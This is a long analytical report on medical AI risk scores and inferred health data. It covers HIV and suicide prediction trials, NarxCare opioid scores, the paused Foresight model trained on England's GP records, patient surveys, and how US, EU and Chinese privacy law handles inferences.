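Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, built a model that uses medical records to estimate which patients are likely to acquire HIV. Its researchers then ran a randomised trial in which some primary care doctors received a prompt before seeing a patient at higher risk, encouraging them to discuss pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that prevents HIV infection. Such a prompt can imply something about the patient's sex life or drug use.

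Slightly more patients of the prompted doctors went on to PrEP care, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prompts had a clear effect only among doctors who had experience treating HIV. Many of the other doctors may have lacked the confidence to start a conversation about PrEP, and a better prediction would not have helped with that.

In an earlier test on past records, the model flagged none of the women who later acquired HIV. A doctor who relied on the prompts could easily assume that a woman did not need PrEP because no prompt appeared for her.

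A doctor can raise PrEP in an ordinary conversation about sexual health without mentioning that a model flagged the patient. This spares the patient embarrassment, particularly if the flag is wrong, as most will be. But the patient then does not learn that the health system has ranked them by HIV risk, so they cannot object. If doctors had the time, they could avoid singling anyone out by offering the same conversation to every adult.

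The US Veterans Health Administration runs a programme called REACH VET, whose model flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk of suicide every month. A coordinator tells these patients' clinicians, who review their treatment and contact them. The clinicians may offer an earlier appointment or help the patient write a safety plan, which lists what to do and whom to call in a crisis.

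The agency's researchers evaluated the programme without randomising anyone. They compared flagged patients' outcomes before and after it began, and used patients just below the cut-off to allow for other changes over time. With the programme, flagged patients attended more appointments and made more safety plans. They had fewer emergency visits, psychiatric admissions and recorded suicide attempts, but deaths by suicide did not clearly change.

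This does not show that the programme fails to prevent suicides, because suicide is rare even among flagged patients. If 1 in 200 of them would otherwise die by suicide within a year, and the calls prevented a fifth of those deaths, clinicians would save one life for every 1,000 patients they called. Only a very large study could detect that. The fall in recorded attempts is encouraging but less reliable, since clinicians often learn of an attempt only if the patient tells them, and a veteran who resented the call might tell them less.

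A suicide flag tends to bring patients more care, while an opioid risk score may lead a doctor to withhold painkillers. The suicide flag can still do harm if other staff read it in the record and begin to treat every complaint as psychiatric.

### Anxiety, stigma and insurance

The main outcomes in these trials and evaluations were treatments, tests, diagnoses and deaths. They did not include anxiety, stigma or effects on insurance, which may be the greatest harms for many patients. For most of the 1,100 people whom PANDA flagged unnecessarily in Ningbo, the worst part was probably waiting for the all-clear after the phone call.

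Anxiety would be the easiest of these to measure. Researchers could send both groups in a trial a short questionnaire after one month and again after a year to see whether the worry lasts. Effects on insurance would take longer to appear. A woman who learns at 45 that she has calcium in her arteries may have to disclose it when she applies for life insurance at 50, long after a six-month trial has ended.

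Some patients would rather not have received the information, and consent makes this hard to study. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, patients gave informed consent in the Taiwanese trial of mortality alerts, but an ethics board waived it in a 43,234-patient trial of ECG alerts for heart attacks. People who value their right not to know are probably less likely to join a trial that asks for consent, so such a trial may underestimate how much distress unrequested findings cause. If researchers told patients their results without asking first, they would include these people but give them information they would have refused.

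## Cases of use without patients' knowledge, and surveys of what patients want

Patients in a trial of AI have an ethics board to protect their interests, and many have signed a consent form. Outside trials, a doctor may act on a risk score that the patient doesn't know exists, as with NarxCare, an American system of opioid risk scores. A health service may also train a model on patients' records without asking them, as with Foresight, which was trained on records from most of England's population.

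### NarxCare's scores

In the United States, pharmacies report to state-run databases when they dispense opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs. Many states require doctors to check the database before prescribing an opioid. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), turns a patient's records in these databases into scores. Doctors and pharmacists in much of the country see the scores, often inside their own record software, but patients usually don't.

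Three of the scores cover opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and run from 000 to 999. They depend on how many prescribers and pharmacies the patient used in the past two years, how large the doses were and how much the prescriptions overlapped. The last digit is the number of prescriptions still active. According to the company, about 75% of patients score below 200 and 1% score above 650. These three scores mostly summarise the record, but a fourth is an inference about the patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose.

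The scores can't distinguish well between a patient who visits many doctors to collect drugs and one who needs many doctors. A woman with cancer might get opioid prescriptions from a surgeon, an oncologist and an emergency doctor, and fill them at whichever pharmacy is nearest. Each new prescriber and pharmacy can raise her score.

### Patients turned away

In 2021, the journalist Maia Szalavitz wrote in Wired about Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A hospital stopped giving her opioids and sent her home while she was still in pain. Her gynaecologist then ended her care and cited a NarxCare report. Kathryn eventually found a likely reason. She had two sick dogs, and the controlled drugs that vets had prescribed for them were in the database under her name.

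The company told Wired that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise an owner's scores. When they do, the owner can correct the error only if she learns that the score exists and works out what went into it. Szalavitz also cited a study in which about a fifth of the patients most likely to be flagged as "doctor shoppers" had cancer, which suggests that pets' prescriptions account for a small share of the errors.

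One patient's story can't show how often doctors refuse treatment because of a score, and some doctors would have refused without one. But a refusal can be dangerous. In a 2021 study of about 114,000 Americans on long-term, high-dose opioids, Agnoli and colleagues found 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years after doctors reduced the dose, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose stayed the same. Doctors may have cut the dose of patients who were already doing badly, so the reduction may not have caused the whole difference.

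Bamboo Health's main reply is that NarxCare supports a doctor's judgement rather than replacing it. Its reports carry a notice that nobody should use them as the only reason to provide or refuse a drug. The notice is sensible, but it does little to change the doctor's incentives. A doctor who ignores a high score may have to explain the decision to a licensing board if the patient dies, but is much less likely to have to explain sending the patient away.

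### Does the score predict overdose?

The company compared the prescription histories of people who died of an overdose with those of other patients, and found that the risk of a fatal overdose rose steeply with the opioid score. Cochran and colleagues (2021) instead compared the score with the answers pharmacy customers in Ohio and Indiana gave to a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. The score separated people at lower and higher risk moderately well.

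Neither study tested whether patients do better when their doctors see the scores. A score can rank patients well by risk but still be a poor reason to refuse one of them treatment. Suppose 1 in 5,000 patients dies of an overdose each year, and patients with very high scores are 20 times as likely as the average patient to die this way. Of every 250 patients with very high scores, 249 would not die of an overdose that year.

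The database also leaves out illegal drugs, including the illicit fentanyl involved in most American overdose deaths. Someone who buys fentanyl on the street and has no prescriptions would score 000. If a doctor stops a patient's prescription and the patient turns to street drugs, her score will fall over time even though her risk of overdose has risen.

A better test would randomly assign clinics to show doctors either the scores or only the list of prescriptions, then count overdoses, cases of untreated pain and patients who lose their doctor. Doctors can notice a dangerous combination of drugs from the list alone, so the scores would have to improve on the list.

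### Foresight

The dispute over Foresight is about whether researchers had permission to train it. Foresight has never left the secure computer system where they trained it, and no doctor has refused anyone treatment because of it.

Foresight reads a patient's coded history and predicts what comes next, much as Comet and Delphi-2M do. According to the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), it can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary at any point in time. That vocabulary has about 40,000 entries, including diagnoses, operations and medications. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes the model's purpose as finding groups of patients at high risk early enough to help them, and helping the National Health Service (NHS) plan. An earlier version used data from only two NHS trusts.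 The researchers wanted national data so that the model would also work for minority groups and people with rare diseases.

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the training data covered 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers' presentation, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The difference may reflect which records they could use, but it hardly affects the argument because both patient counts include most of the country's population.

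### Data collected for Covid

In 2020, the government directed NHS England's predecessor to collect coded records from general practitioners (GPs) for Covid-19 planning and research. The collection covered the whole coded GP history of every patient in England except those who had opted out with their GP, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). This is a complaint by medConfidential, a campaign group for medical privacy, to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

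Researchers from University College London and King's College London accessed the data through the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). They began work on Foresight in 2023 and announced it in May 2025.

Within a month, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA, the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse that GPs had not known that Covid data was being used to train an AI model, so it was unclear to them whether the correct processes had been followed (*NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*). Kamila Hawthorne, the RCGP's chair, argued in a statement that patients need to trust that their data is used only in ways they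 have permitted (RCGP, 2025).

Hawthorne's point about permission is slightly wrong, because nobody asked patients individually about the Covid research either. Patients had a public promise about what their data would be used for. Such a promise may matter even more when people had little say in the collection, since it is most of what protects them.

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) gives the fullest account of NHS England's defence, which was that only approved researchers could work with the data, only inside its secure environment, and that staff checked any results before releasing them. NHS England also said that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

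That last point and the BMA's can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. medConfidential cites official minutes from February 2024, which say the application went to the GP group in June 2020 and July 2021. Work on Foresight started two years later. The GPs had apparently reviewed a broad agreement about heart disease and Covid, and HDR UK's centre later approved individual projects under it. Nothing in the minutes indicates that the GPs reviewed Foresight.

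### Was it Covid research?

The researchers had a reasonable case that some of the work was Covid research. Earlier illnesses affect how severe a patient's Covid is, so a model that predicts Covid outcomes needs a broad medical history. But Chris Tomlinson, who led the work, told The Independent that the team was also testing how well the model predicted hospitalisation, death and the onset of over 1,000 conditions. Predicting arthritis in someone who never had Covid is hard to describe as Covid research, although a researcher could say that the test only checks whether the model has learned medicine properly.

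NHS England describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". A loose reading of that limit would include almost every illness since 2020.

medConfidential says that the original publicity barely mentioned the restriction to Covid research. This is fair as a complaint about emphasis. The announcement from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre does mention it, but only near the end, as a current restriction that the researchers hoped to expand. The researchers also stated it in their slides, so they were not hiding it from their colleagues.

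NHS England's technical controls can stop someone from stealing a record, but they don't show that the people with access are using the records for the promised purpose. They also don't address medConfidential's worry that the model itself may contain patient data. Researchers could check for this inside the secure environment by running tests like those the MIT team ran on EHRMamba2.

### The regulator and the preprint

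Foresight was still on hold in autumn 2026, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. The ICO looked into the case, but its report does not seem to be public. An entry in the ICO's log of information requests, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows only that the ICO released part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and withheld the rest.

medConfidential gives its own account of the outcome. HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO accepted that NHS England was the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use data, and the complaint against HDR UK fell away. medConfidential also says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. If both are right, the regulator found a fault without finding that HDR UK was legally responsible for it. It is hard to be sure without the report itself.

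In August 2026, the researchers posted a preprint about the project. medConfidential treats the preprint as a confession, but the quoted passages support only some of medConfidential's claims.

| medConfidential's claim | What the quoted passage supports |
|---|---|
| The preprint contains no checked results | Yes. Nobody had asked to export any results before the pause |
| The project has no evidence of success | Partly. The team had trained several versions and measured their performance, but outsiders can't see the results |
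| HDR UK controlled access to the data | Weakly. People who want access should contact HDR UK "in the first instance", which doesn't show who decides |
| One senior researcher approved the project herself | No. The preprint credits her with having "coordinated approvals", which could mean getting them from others |

NHS England's case study still describes Foresight as demonstrating "significant potential benefits", which is embarrassing because nobody outside the secure environment has seen evidence of them. The model may predict as well as Delphi-2M does, but nobody can check because of the pause.

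medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that the team has not submitted Foresight for approval through the usual process, which involves an independent advisory group. HDR UK's other pending projects did go through it, starting in June 2025. By medConfidential's account, the group at first declined to support most of them. That is a reason to doubt the charity's earlier approvals in general, but it doesn't show what the group would have decided about Foresight.

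The government has since widened the permitted uses of the Covid collection. According to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, approved studies may now receive GP data about their own participants who gave explicit consent, or who can't decide for themselves if the law on mental capacity allows it. This would help a study like UK Biobank, whose volunteers signed up for research, but it would not cover a model trained on nearly everyone in England.

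### Do patients want to be told?

Most patients say they want to know when AI is involved in their care. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,000 American adults how important it was that someone notify them when AI is used in their care. About 63% chose the strongest answer and 5% the weakest. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI for things like diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable.

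People would probably have been less uncomfortable if the question had described AI as assisting a doctor instead of using the word "relied". Survey respondents can also easily say they want to be notified, because the question doesn't mention the time it takes to read a notice. If a hospital uses AI to schedule appointments, sort messages and read scans, patients may soon ignore notices about it.

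Kathryn needed to know that she had a high score, what had raised it and whom to ask for a correction, so a general notice would have done little for her. Surveys that ask only whether patients want to know that AI is in use can't show how many want the kind of detail she needed, or would use it.

### Sharing a record and accepting a prediction

The Health Foundation, a charity, surveyed about 7,200 people in the UK in 2024, and roughly three quarters supported the use of at least some of their health data to develop AI. This suggests that the public might have accepted a project like Foresight if someone had asked first. The result doesn't justify not asking, because supporting the use of some data doesn't mean supporting the use of a full medical history, and about a quarter of people didn't support the use of any.

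People were more willing to share data about their eyes than about their sexual health, but how embarrassing data seems is a poor guide to what AI can infer from it. AI can infer a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and, less reliably, whether the patient smokes, so people who agree to share eye data may reveal more than they meant to.

Fewer surveys cover predictions directly. Nong, Adler-Milstein and Platt (2024) surveyed about 1,500 American adults on how comfortable they were with different uses of predictive models. People were more comfortable with models that guide medical care than with models used for hospital administration, such as those that predict whether a patient will pay the bill. Both kinds of model could use the same record, so patients seem to care what a prediction is for, which a question about sharing data can't measure.

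It is harder to say whether patients want predictions they never asked for. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) asked more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about future events, such as when their partner would die. Between 85% and 90% would not want to know about bad events. But the events in the survey were certain, and nobody could change them. A patient who can take a statin has a much better reason to want to hear about the calcium in her arteries, so the result applies more to dementia forecasts than to most of what AI finds in a scan.

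### What people do

People don't always do what they tell researchers they will. Before a genetic test for Huntington's disease existed, surveys found that most people at risk intended to take it. When it became available, fewer than a quarter did in most countries. If researchers had relied on those surveys and given everyone at risk their result, they would have told many people something they didn't want to know. Surveys that ask patients today about a hypothetical AI forecast of dementia may also overestimate how many would want it.

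Stated support for data sharing is high until a particular project becomes controversial. In 2021, the NHS announced a plan to collect GP records for research and planning, and more than a million people in England opted out of data sharing in about a month. Stanciuc (2026) reports about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs that the cause was mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies the NHS with data software.

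Those 60,000 people are only about 0.1% of England's population, and the minister's explanation is not survey evidence of their reasons. But if Frith is right, many of them objected to a company rather than to medical research, and researchers still lose access to their records. A survey that asks about "the NHS" or "researchers" without naming a company will miss this kind of objection.

Conversely, people who have not opted out do not necessarily support the use of their data. Many don't know that they can opt out, or what it would achieve. The national opt-out did not apply to the Covid collection, because of an exception for the pandemic. A patient who had registered a national opt-out years earlier could still have had her record used to train Foresight, unless she had also opted out with her GP.

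### What clinicians fear

In *Physicians’ ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine*, Kahraman, Aktas and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 doctors employed through a university in Turkey. Privacy was the ethical issue the doctors raised most often (57.9%), followed by benefit and harm (52.6%), responsibility (42.1%) and informed consent (21.1%). These percentages fit a group of 19 doctors, not 25, so probably 11 doctors mentioned privacy and 4 mentioned consent. Only five of the 25 had any experience of AI in medicine.

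One of the doctors, a chest specialist, imagined a patient with AIDS whose diagnosis is known everywhere he goes because someone has pooled and shared his data. The doctors were mostly thinking of leaks like this one, which disclose a fact already in the record, but the same fear would apply to a model that inferred the diagnosis.

They disagreed about what to tell patients. One surgeon thought a single sentence on the consent form, stating that AI is part of the procedure, would be enough. Another wanted patients to know, before signing, that the system makes mistakes. A radiologist pointed out that there was no rule about whether to tell patients at all, and asked whether the hospital, the doctor or the software company would be responsible if a patient consented and then came to harm.

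For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees also raised the issue of responsibility. They worried about systems that present errors as certain and about colleagues who rely on them too much, particularly for drug doses and interactions. But they supported using AI to screen patients and flag those at risk, as long as a professional makes the decision. NarxCare officially leaves the decision to a professional too, which suggests that this condition protects patients less than the interviewees hoped.

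In England, each GP practice is legally responsible for its patients' records. Ali (2026), a trainee GP, objects in the opinion piece *Data sovereignty and stewardship* to a proposal to shift control of those records from clinicians to politicians. GPs have a professional interest in keeping that control, and patients might gain from research that a cautious practice would block. But a patient who tells her doctor about an abortion or a drug problem is trusting that doctor, and she may say less next time if she thinks a minister can decide who else uses the information.

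## How privacy and health law treats inferred information

Suppose a woman has never told a doctor how much she drinks, and a model estimates from her records that she has a 30% chance of being addicted to alcohol. Her legal protection depends mostly on who made the estimate, what data they used and where she lives, so a hospital and a shopping app could hold the same estimate under very different rules.

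### An American hospital's estimate

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main medical privacy law in the United States, applies to health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. Tian and Ning (2026) note in *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* that HIPAA protects identifiable information about a person's past, present or future health. This includes information that a hospital creates itself, so an estimate that a patient has an addiction has the same basic protection as a diagnosis.

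The hospital can still use the estimate for treatment, billing and its own operations without asking the woman, and it can send the estimate to another doctor who treats her. It generally needs her written permission to give the estimate to her employer or a life insurer. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to tell her that the estimate exists.

Records of addiction treatment can have more legal protection than an inference that someone has an addiction. Separate federal rules, known as Part 2, generally bar anyone from using a specialised addiction programme's records against a patient in court without the patient's consent or a court order. These rules usually don't cover a general hospital's guess that someone who never sought treatment has an addiction.

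If the woman learns of the estimate, she can ask for a copy. Her right of access covers her medical and billing records and anything else the hospital uses to make decisions about individuals. If her doctor consults the estimate before prescribing, she should be able to get it, normally within 30 days. She probably can't get it if the hospital uses it only to plan how many addiction nurses to hire.

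She can also ask the hospital to amend the estimate, but it can refuse if the information is accurate and complete, or if someone else created it. The second ground matters for scores from outside the hospital. Kathryn, the student whose dogs' prescriptions were in the database under her name, might have found a NarxCare score in her hospital record but been unable to make the hospital change it. If the hospital refuses a request, the patient can add a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must include when it later discloses the disputed information.

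### After the names are gone

HIPAA offers hospitals two ways to de-identify records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes the identifiers listed in the rule and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify a patient. Under expert determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA no longer applies to records de-identified either way, and a recipient can sell them or train models on them unless a contract or another law prevents it.

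Models could still infer a patient's borough from redacted notes at NYU Langone, but this does not mean the hospital broke the Safe Harbor rule. Under government guidance, knowing about such studies does not count as actual knowledge that particular records are identifiable. The second route, expert determination, is better suited to long notes because the expert has to consider what a recipient could combine with the records. Both routes cover only whether someone could identify the patient, not what a model trained on the records could infer about other people.

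Under HIPAA, a company could train an addiction-prediction model on de-identified records without the patients' permission. HIPAA would protect the result if a hospital then ran the model on a named patient, but not if a shopping app ran a similar model on its customers' purchases.

Patients have had little success challenging such transfers. Tian and Ning describe *Dinerstein v. Google*, in which the University of Chicago Medical Center had given Google years of de-identified records to train an algorithm that predicts patients' health care needs. A federal appeals court dismissed a patient's claim because he had not shown a sufficiently concrete harm. This requirement works better for a leaked diagnosis than for a prediction, because a model may harm people whose records were not used to train it.

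### Employers and insurers

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) prohibits American health insurers, and employers with at least 15 workers, from discriminating based on genetic information. Genetic information includes genetic tests and the illnesses of a person's relatives. The alcoholism of the woman's father would count as her genetic information, but her own liver tests and history of falls would not. GINA doesn't make clear whether a score that combines all three is genetic information. It also doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

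Other laws fill some of these gaps. The Affordable Care Act stops most health insurers from charging people more because they are ill. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment. An employer that rejected the woman because a model labelled her an alcoholic might therefore break the law even if she never drank.

A forecast may receive less protection. In *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the Americans with Disabilities Act did not cover an employer's fear that an applicant would develop an impairment later. An employer could try to use that reasoning to defend a decision based on a prediction that a worker would become addicted within five years. That worker may need protection even more, because she can't prove the forecast wrong.

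### A shopping app's estimate

HIPAA doesn't cover most companies that infer health from ordinary behaviour. The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to address this. Under the act, "collecting" health data includes inferring it, and health data include information that a company derives from nonhealth data by means such as machine learning. The act lists "emergent" data, the term Marks uses, as an example of such information.

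Since 2024, a company in Washington has needed a consumer's consent to make such an inference, unless it needs the inference to provide something the consumer asked for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The company needs separate consent to share the result and a signed authorisation to sell it. The consumer can ask for the data and a list of everyone who received it, and can have the data deleted, even from backups.

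An inference can count as health data even if it is uncertain. Washington's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) gives the example of a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score", like the one behind the Target case. A score that uses purchases of unscented lotion to estimate whether a shopper is pregnant is health data, even though the purchase record alone may not be. An app that estimated alcohol addiction from wine purchases would also need consent.

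The act is less useful against the hospital or an employer. It exempts patient information that HIPAA protects, and it doesn't protect people acting as employees or regulate government agencies. It also excludes research that an independent ethics board has approved and oversees. Its definition of de-identified data is stricter than HIPAA's, because it rules out data that someone could reasonably use to infer information about an identifiable person. But the act exempts medical records that a hospital has de-identified under HIPAA, and a model could probably infer the most from those records.

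### Inferred health data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both hospitals and shops. Article 9 prohibits using special categories of personal data, including data about health, racial or ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, care by a professional with a duty of secrecy, and some research, but not a company's ordinary commercial interest.

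The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has applied this rule to information that someone could deduce. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations online, some of which named the official's partner. The court held that the partner's name was special-category data because a reader could work out the official's sexual orientation from it.

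In Case C-21/23 (2024), the court extended this reasoning to inferences that are only probable. A German pharmacy sold medicines through Amazon, and customers entered their names, addresses and orders. The court held that these orders were health data, even for medicines that need no prescription, and even though the buyer might have been ordering for someone else. It had already held in a case about Meta, C-252/21 (2023), that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

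The woman's 30% estimate is therefore very likely to be health data, whether a hospital or a shop produced it. This is clearly better than the American approach, where her protection depends heavily on the kind of organisation.

The rulings could also cover too much data. An ordinary person could make the deductions from the partner's name and the pharmacy order, but a trained model can infer traits from data that look meaningless to people. If data were sensitive whenever some model could infer a trait from them, almost every purchase history would qualify, and companies would need an exception just to keep one. Applying the strict rules only when someone tries to draw the inference would be more workable, but the rulings do not clearly adopt this approach.

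The GDPR's list of special categories does not include poverty. A chest X-ray is health data, but if a company infers from it how the patient pays for care and stores that inference separately, the inference is not necessarily special-category data. The ordinary GDPR rules would still apply to it.

The GDPR also limits decisions that computers make without meaningful human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies strongly on the score. A medical risk score could fall under the same rule if doctors nearly always followed it. A notice like NarxCare's would not settle whether the rule applies, because it wouldn't show what doctors do in practice.

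### The AI Act's ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferences about addiction or other health conditions, so it does not apply to the woman's estimate.

The Act's ban might apply to a system that inferred patients' race from X-rays. The Act defines biometric data as data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and gives facial images and fingerprints as examples. An X-ray could fit this definition, although legislators were probably not thinking of one. The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data. A researcher who labelled X-rays by race to check a diagnostic model for bias would have a good argument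 that the exception applied, and a much stronger one than a clinic that inferred each patient's race to treat them differently.

The Act regulates other uses without banning them. For example, it classifies AI that sets prices for life or health insurance as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight. An insurer could comply with those duties and still charge the woman more if other laws allowed it to use her data.

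### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI Act amendments, which include postponed deadlines, have been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the agreement on these amendments also covers using special-category data to detect bias. This should help researchers check whether a model works worse for patients of a particular race, which requires knowing or estimating patients' race.

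The data protection part is not yet law, so the existing GDPR rules still apply. Member governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is due to agree its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The institutions then have to negotiate.

The governments want to state explicitly that companies can use personal data without consent to develop and operate AI, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". The campaign group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), argues that AI companies' profits would then generally outweigh people's rights. On KIberblick's less drastic reading of the same text, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object. noyb is probably right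 that many companies would decide in their own favour, since they would make the first assessment.

The exception for special-category data would be narrower. According to KIberblick, such data could remain in training data only if they were included incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued that the Commission's original version would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data.

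This exception could let a chatbot company keep a few forum posts in which people discuss their drinking, but it would not let a company deliberately collect medical records to build an addiction model. The duty to keep such posts out of the output would protect the people who wrote them, but not a later user whose addiction the chatbot inferred from her own messages. She would still depend on the general rules for health data.

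The governments also propose that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, should not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them. A company could then train an addiction model on coded records without the GDPR applying, although it would apply when a hospital used the model on a named patient. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data. Their proposed rule on coded data would bring back part of that plan.

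### The European Health Data Space

From 26 March 2029, a new EU regulation establishing the European Health Data Space (EHDS) will make health records much easier to use for research. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, hospitals and other data holders will have to supply records to a national health data access body, which will issue permits to researchers and companies. Permitted purposes include training and testing AI. Permit holders will work inside a secure computer system and can take out only non-personal data.

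The regulation prohibits permit holders from using the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm a person or group, such as refusing someone a job or raising their insurance premiums. Breaking these rules, or trying to re-identify a patient, can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These prohibitions apply to data obtained through a permit, which leaves a possible gap. Suppose a developer trains an addiction model inside the secure system, shows that it contains no personal data, and takes it out. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on information its customers supplied. The insurer is not using anyone's EHDS data, so the ban on insurance decisions may not apply. An access body could try to prevent this by refusing the permit, because the regulation also prohibits developing products that may harm individuals.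 But it would have to foresee the sale, which the developer might not have planned yet.

Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their minds later. Opting out does not affect permits that the access body has already issued. A permit can last ten years and be extended once for up to ten more, so a project could keep using a patient's record long after the patient opted out. Member states can also allow certain public bodies, and others doing public health work, to use data from people who opted out if they can't get the information any other way.

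Opting out of secondary use won't protect the woman from the addiction model either. Her hospital can still run a model trained on other patients' records, because using it in her care is not secondary use.

### How a finding returns to the patient

The regulation also creates a duty to pass on significant findings about a patient's health. For example, a researcher with a permit who is studying addiction might notice what looks like a tumour on a lung scan. The researcher has only a code number for the patient and must not try to identify her.

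The researcher must report the finding to the access body, which passes it to the hospital that supplied the scan. The hospital can use its key to match the code to a name. It then informs the patient or her doctor under the conditions set by national law, unless she has asked not to know. The articles that create these duties set no deadlines.

*D8.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding guideline from an EU-funded project, describes the limits of this duty. The access body does not check the finding medically or contact the patient, and researchers do not have to search for findings outside their approved work. Full anonymisation protects a patient's identity but also prevents anyone from warning her about a finding, because no key connects the data to her.

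The regulation doesn't define "significant". Misek and colleagues suggest considering whether a finding is new, medically relevant and possible to act on. Confirming a gene mutation is not a significant finding if researchers selected the patients for having it, but discovering a serious heart risk in the same study could be.

The guideline's examples include cancer-related mutations, abnormal laboratory results and lung nodules. An addiction score is harder to classify because, although it could be new to the patient's doctor and doctors can treat addiction, it is weak evidence about any one person. If researchers sent every flag to hospitals and hospitals told the patients, many people would receive a false warning, since most flags for a rare trait are wrong.

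The penalties could encourage researchers to report too much. Failing to report a significant finding can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, while reporting a doubtful one carries little risk for the researcher. But since researchers don't have to look for findings, cautious researchers may design studies that reveal as few as possible. National authorities could reduce both problems by deciding in advance how certain a finding must be before anyone reports it.

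Misek and colleagues also leave each country to decide how patients can exercise their right not to know. That right works only if someone asks patients before there is a finding. The organisation that contacts a patient may also be one she doesn't know, because data holders include disease registries as well as hospitals.

These rules will apply to most hospital records from 2029 and to genetic data, which produce some of the clearest findings, from 26 March 2031.

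### China

Tian and Ning explain that China's Personal Information Protection Law treats information as sensitive if its leak or illegal use is likely to injure a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property, and that the law names medical and health information as an example. An organisation needs a person's separate consent to process sensitive information.

This definition suits inferences well, because inferring that someone has an addiction can harm their dignity wherever the data came from. It could also cover traits missing from the EU's list, such as poverty. But Chinese law has no settled definition of health information, and medical confidentiality rules mainly apply to hospitals and doctors, not to the companies that build the models.

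Tian and Ning propose a dedicated law on health information that would explicitly cover "health-prediction information". They would also replace the uniform requirement of separate consent with levels of consent that depend on risk. This would reduce the number of consent requests, which people may otherwise accept without reading. But someone would have to judge the risk in advance, and AI often reveals sensitive traits in data that seemed harmless.

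### Can a patient correct a probability?

The table shows what the woman could demand from different holders of the same estimate.

| Who holds the estimate | Main law | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital in the United States | HIPAA | A copy if it informs decisions about individuals; an amendment or a statement of disagreement |
| A shopping app in Washington State | My Health My Data Act | A copy, a list of recipients, and deletion |
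| A hospital or company in the EU | GDPR | A copy, correction or additional information, and sometimes deletion |
| A hospital or company in China | Personal Information Protection Law | A copy, correction, and sometimes deletion |

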